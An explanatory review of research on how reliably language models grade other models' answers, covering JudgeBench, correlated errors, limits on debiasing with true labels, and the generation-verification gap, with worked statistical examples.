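Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Every model then graded the answers of all 15 without an answer key. The better the model that wrote the answers, the smaller the share of its mistakes the graders caught. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. All the models answered the same problems, so problem difficulty can't explain much of the drop. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2 and Qwen2, where a fixed grader was less useful for filtering the answers of larger models.

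Wrong solutions from weaker models more often contained obvious faults, such as contradictions. When stronger models were wrong, they tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

A grader's accuracy generally rose with its own ability to solve the problems, but the pattern depended on how hard the problems were. On medium problems, accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard ones, it levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and hardly rose in the other two subjects. When used to filter the strongest models' answers, GPT-4o was little better than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

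An older study, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found signs of the same problem. It had eight models judge pairs of solutions to math problems. When exactly one solution was right, the four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters chose it 51% to 60% of the time, while Qwen 2 72B chose it 73% to 86% of the time. When the right solution came from the weaker of the two models being judged, the four larger graders often chose the stronger model's wrong one. Stephan and colleagues suspect that the stronger model's writing style misled the graders, since swapping or hiding the numbers in the solutions often left the verdict unchanged. But a problem that a strong model gets wrong may also be hard for the grader, which could then reach the same wrong answer by itself.

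### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* from pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which is right. The labels come from answer keys and program tests instead of human preferences. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

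The score is both-order accuracy, except that one right verdict and one tie also count as correct. These were some of the first scores:

| Grader | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

The Llama scores rise with size, but a reasoning model beat the largest Llama by 24 points. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That is too harsh, because random guessing scores only 25% on both-order accuracy.

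Graders have clearly become much better at this test since then, even if the scoring rules differ slightly. In the 2026 studies of decision models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 both scored about 93%, and even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached 84% with reasoning.

However, the answers in JudgeBench come from models released in 2024. Tan and colleagues showed how much this matters by building a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, on which Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The other graders lost between 1 and 7 points, so most of Claude's drop came from judging its own answers. Some drop was inevitable, because the method selects questions that the model writing the answers handles inconsistently. Testing whether GPT-6 can grade models like itself would require a new set built from GPT-6's answers.

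Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the questions themselves. Overall solving and judging scores were close, at 54.6% and 56.6% for GPT-4o and 64.6% and 64.3% for Claude, but the difference varied by subject. GPT-4o judged mathematics better than it solved it (75% against 59%), while all four models were worse at judging code than at writing it. Claude, for example, solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly.

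### How an accurate grader can get a ranking wrong

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a fairly accurate grader can still rank strong models badly. They marked the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024 using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU questions right, as the key. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

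A model that is better than the grader loses marks whenever it is right and the grader is wrong. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the grader is right on 79% of them. Two better models are right on all of those and some others, for totals of 85% and 90%. The first model agrees with the grader on the 79% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong, so it scores 94%. The second scores 79% plus 10%, or 89%. The grader therefore ranks the weaker model higher, and adding more questions would not correct the ranking.

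This set-up is simpler than most real grading because the grader never reads the other model's reasoning. If it did, a good or bad argument might persuade it to accept an answer it would not have given. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general result: if a grader agrees with the true labels at a rate *r*, the average score it gives a model can be wrong by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. Without further information, the grader can therefore be trusted to rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 42 points at 79% agreement and 2 points at 99%.

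### Why debiasing can save at most half the labels

Debiasing uses a small number of true labels, from experts or an answer key, to correct a large number of cheap verdicts. Let *s* be the true score of an answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *s̃* be the grader's verdict. With verdicts on *N* answers, and both verdicts and true labels on *n* others, the basic estimate of a model's accuracy is

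$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

The first term is the grader's average verdict, and the second is the average correction on the labelled answers. If the grader passes 60% of the answers, but its verdicts on the labelled ones are 20 points too low on average, the estimate is 80%. This method is right on average, but the correction is noisy because it comes from only *n* answers. A refined version gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

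Dorner and colleagues proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of true labels by more than half. Their proof has two steps. The first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. It shows that even with unlimited verdicts, *n* true labels can be worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

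labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the verdicts and the true scores. The second step shows that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half if the grader's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy.

One can see why by counting rejected answers. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *r* the share that the grader rejects, and *u* the share that are wrong and rejected. The model's accuracy is 1 − *w*, and the grader's agreement is 1 − *w* − *r* + 2*u*. If agreement is no higher than accuracy, *u* is at most *r*/2, so at least half of the answers the grader rejects are actually right. The squared correlation is

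$$\rho^2 = \frac{u/w-r}{1-r}\times\frac{u/r-w}{1-w}$$

When the correlation is positive, the first factor is at most 1, because the grader can't reject more wrong answers than there are. The second is at most (½ − *w*)/(1 − *w*), which is less than one half. With these limits, the first formula gives a maximum saving of 2(1 − *w*), or twice the model's accuracy, so only a nearly perfect model could approach the limit of two.

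In this invented example, a new model gets 800 of every 1,000 answers right. Without a grader, its developer would need 1,000 true labels to measure the model's accuracy precisely enough.

| Right answers rejected (of 800) | Wrong answers rejected (of 200) | Agreement | *ρ*² | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 0.14 | 859 |
| 200 | 200 | 80% | 0.375 | 625 |
| 25 | 175 | 95% | 0.71 | 288 |

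The first grader's average verdict happens to be exactly right, but nobody can know that without checking, so it saves only 14% of the labels. The second catches every wrong answer and saves as many labels as a grader with 80% agreement can. The third is much more accurate than the model it grades, so the limit doesn't apply.

The paper's experiments fit the theory. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as graders, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when strong graders marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but the saving still stayed below a factor of two for models at least as good as the grader. The limit rises if the grader is better than the model. For example, if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving is a factor of four.

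The limit covers only unbiased methods, so a method that accepts some bias could do better. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate together with the grader's error rates, which they restrict to a plausible range. Their method cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. When they treated confident and unconfident verdicts separately, the reduction was up to about 30%, and it was largest when true labels were scarce. These gains are useful but too small to replace most of the labels.

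### Sharing one correction between models

Developers could save more labels by measuring a grader's error rates once and using them to correct the scores of every model. Fiedler shows how badly this can go wrong. The standard correction subtracts the share of wrong answers that the grader passes and divides by Youden's *J*. If models A and B share the same correction, the subtraction cancels out, and the corrected difference is

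$$\frac{\text{raw score of A}-\text{raw score of B}}{J}$$

Since *J* is normally between 0 and 1, applying the same correction to both models makes the raw difference between their scores larger but can't change which model is ahead. If the grader has ranked the models wrongly, the correction makes the mistake look more convincing.

This happened in the reversed biology comparison from Fiedler's study, where Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

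| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate debiasing for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction with Mistral Large gave a 95% interval of −49.3 to −19.4, which made the wrong conclusion look certain. Separate debiasing with the refined method that Dorner and colleagues analysed gave the right direction but exaggerated the lead.

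Measuring *J* separately for each model would have given a warning in biology, where the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. It would not have been enough in mathematics, where the difference in *J* was not statistically significant. The two models were almost equal in mathematics, but the shared correction still showed a significant lead for Qwen with both graders. Fiedler recommends checking *J* for every model before sharing a correction, which uses up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

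### Whether more capable models make the same mistakes

A grader is likely to miss a mistake that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, models weaker than the grader scored too high and stronger ones scored too low.

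Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using *κ_p*, a version of Cohen's kappa. *κ_p* measures how often two models would give the same answer if each chose according to its probabilities, and corrects for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 80% of the time, *κ_p* is 0.42. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with ability. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

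A grader's similarity to the model it is marking also affects the grade. Goel and colleagues had nine graders mark 39 models' written answers without a key. Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. All nine graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. This correlation was weaker for larger graders, falling from 0.60 to 0.42 between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 and from 0.65 to 0.45 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Greater size therefore seems to reduce this bias within a family but not remove it.

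More recent graders show the same trend. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with five open models of up to 9 billion parameters on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three leading models averaged 92% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.56, while the open models averaged 66% with a correlation of 0.20. At 92% accuracy, a correlation of 0.56 means two graders share about 60% of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between ordinary LLM graders and decision models such as Jev, and using each vendor's more expensive version didn't remove the correlation.

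Some of these shared errors may actually be mistakes in the labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the graders otherwise made independent mistakes, graders with a measured accuracy of 92% would have an error correlation of 0.56, the same as Hossain and colleagues found. When they tested this by altering up to 10% of the labels, the average correlation barely changed. But they report this result for the weaker graders, whose many real errors would hide the effect of wrong labels. Wrong answer keys could also have inflated the similarity between accurate models in the two earlier studies. Shared errors probably do increase with ability, but measuring by how much would require carefully rechecked labels.

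### Whether checking improves faster than answering

Song and colleagues measured how much a model gains by checking its own work. The model answers each question many times, scores its answers and discards those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the full set. The relative gap divides this gain by the share of answers that were wrong before filtering. For example, if filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 46%, the gap is 6 points and the relative gap is 10%. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the gap is 2 points but the relative gap is 20%.

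On mathematical problems, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models. With some methods, such as reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. This means that larger models removed a greater share of their remaining errors. The absolute gap showed no such trend, as larger models also had fewer errors to remove. Whether checking improves faster than answering therefore depends on which gap is measured.

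The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen2 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gained less than one point from filtering, probably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering didn't help the models with up to 7 billion parameters, but it raised the 72B model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. No model between 7B and 72B was included, so the improvement may not have been sudden. The smaller models' lack of improvement is surprising, because checking a finished sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that these models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

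### Where graders have an advantage

Some answers are far easier to check than to produce. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved doesn't apply to such tasks, because a grader can be more accurate than the model it evaluates without being more capable overall. They also make an exception for tasks with plenty of data for training a specialist grader.

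JudgeBench offers some evidence for specialist graders. A preference model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 62.3% on answers from the much stronger GPT-4o, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary Llama. Part of this lead comes from the scoring rule, because the order of the answers doesn't affect a preference model. When the answers were shown in only one order, the ordinary Llama was right about 55% of the time, so the specialist's advantage in judgement was probably closer to 7 points.

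Several weak graders can also do better together than alone. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines their scores to choose among many answers to the same question. In this paper, the "gap" is the difference between the share of questions where the chosen answer is right and the share where at least one of the answers is right. The method kept narrowing that gap as the number of answers grew, while other methods stopped improving after a few answers.

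Reference answers help because graders often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the answer they are grading. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the grader's own solution in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. A correct reference would prevent such errors. This fits the large benefit Zheng and colleagues saw with GPT-4. For code, running the program against tests avoids the weakness JudgeBench graders showed when they judged programs by reading them. The quality of the tests then matters more than the size of the grader, and a faulty program can still pass if the tests miss its mistake.
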